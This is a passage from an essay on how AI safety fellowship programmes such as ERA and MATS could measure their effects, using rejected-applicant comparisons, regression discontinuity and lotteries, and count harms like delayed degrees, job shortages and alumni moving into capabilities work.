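Programmes could measure fellows' research skill by having researchers mark their research plans, instead of asking fellows to rate themselves. Each fellow would write a two-page plan for a new project in the first week and another in the last, and two researchers would mark them without knowing which came first. Almost any programme could afford this at 20 minutes a reading and £40 an hour.

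A programme could best estimate what its fellows would have done without it by following rejected applicants. The 49 people whom ERA interviewed but turned down in 2023 would be a useful comparison group because they had already done better than most applicants. ERA could check public profiles and publications 18 months after the decision to see how many people in each group were working full-time on a relevant risk. To reduce bias, it should publish its definition of relevant work beforehand and have someone who doesn't know who won a place classify people. It would also need the applicants' consent or another legal basis, and the simplest option is to ask for consent with a tick-box on the next application form.

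A statistician could use a regression discontinuity design, plotting later careers against application scores and looking for a jump at the cut-off. People just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike, because scores are imprecise. When a senior researcher looked back at first impressions of 60 junior AI safety researchers, two of the strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

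One summer's data wouldn't be enough. Suppose 18 of 30 fellows enter the field, compared with 12 of 30 similar people who missed a place. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with such small groups the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 45 points, so the programme might have had no effect. A study would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. ERA would have to combine several cohorts or pool its records with other programmes.

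This method also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. Many organisers believe that two or three outstanding fellows account for most of a programme's value, and those fellows were never close to rejection. But they are the most likely to have succeeded without the programme. The effect on borderline applicants is still what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for ten more places.

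A lottery would give the most convincing evidence of whether a fellowship makes a difference. A programme with 30 places could fill 20 on merit and draw lots for the other ten among the next 20 applicants, so that only luck would separate those who got a place from those who didn't. If the programme explained this in advance, applicants who lost the draw would have less reason to feel cheated than applicants rejected by half a point on a noisy score. Because the groups would be so small, one programme would need about ten years to produce a useful result, but five programmes using the same rules could produce one in two years.

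MATS would find a lottery particularly difficult, because its mentors volunteer their time and expect to choose whom they work with. Its most important results, such as new research organisations, also tend to appear 6 to 18 months after the programme, and people who expect very powerful AI within a few years don't want to wait that long or risk a weaker cohort. These are fair objections to a lottery for every place, but they apply much less to a lottery among applicants whom the mentors can't rank, and not at all to looking up what past rejected applicants went on to do.

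None of these designs shows whether somebody else would have done an alumnus's job equally well. Only the employer can judge that, so when an organisation hires a former fellow, the programme could ask the manager who the runner-up was and how much worse that person would have been. MATS already knows whom to ask because it has interviewed AI safety organisations about the talent they need.

### Counting the harm

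A programme that counts only jobs and papers will miss the fellows it made worse off. ERA's winter fellowship requires students to interrupt their studies, yet none of the main programmes seems to publish how many fellows finish their degrees late or never return. Leaving a degree can be a good decision, so a follow-up survey should ask former fellows whether they regret leaving as well as whether they graduated.

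Some fellows may train for jobs that don't exist. In 2023 ERA was highly confident that the field was short of people. By one estimate, research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while the worst shortages are of senior mentors and people who can run organisations. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that most programmes select for research and leave too few people for advocacy and management. The 17 ERA alumni who went on to another fellowship may have been building their skills or may have failed to find a job, and a list of alumni can't show which. Programmes could report how many months each fellow took to find paid work, and count those still looking.

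Experienced people from other industries are competing with fellows for the same jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who had made substantial efforts to enter the field. Surveys of fellowship alumni would miss most people like them, even though they may be the ones turned down when a fellow is hired.

Weak papers take up other people's time, because somebody has to read them to find out that they are weak. *AI safety undervalues founders* proposes high standards for research grants and for later programmes such as MATS to address the worry about falling quality. This would protect the funders' money but do little for a student who spends two years on fellowships before learning that they don't meet the standard. Honest feedback from a mentor in the first summer would be kinder to that student.

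A fellowship may add to the danger it was meant to reduce. Clay estimated that about 30 alumni in the dataset, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. MATS listed three alumni working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful, including one on the team that does the initial training of Anthropic's models. People in the field disagree about whether such jobs do harm. A programme that thinks they do should subtract from its total the alumni who took these jobs but would not have done so without the fellowship.

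The fellows whose confidence fell sharply in 2022 also deserve attention. ERA saw a moderate risk that a bad experience would put fellows off the field, and wrote in 2023 that it had seen no sign of this. But people who left unhappy are probably the least likely to answer a survey, and 28 of the 78 fellows in 2022 did not return the final one. An organiser could phone ten of them in a day, and might learn more than from another round of satisfaction scores.
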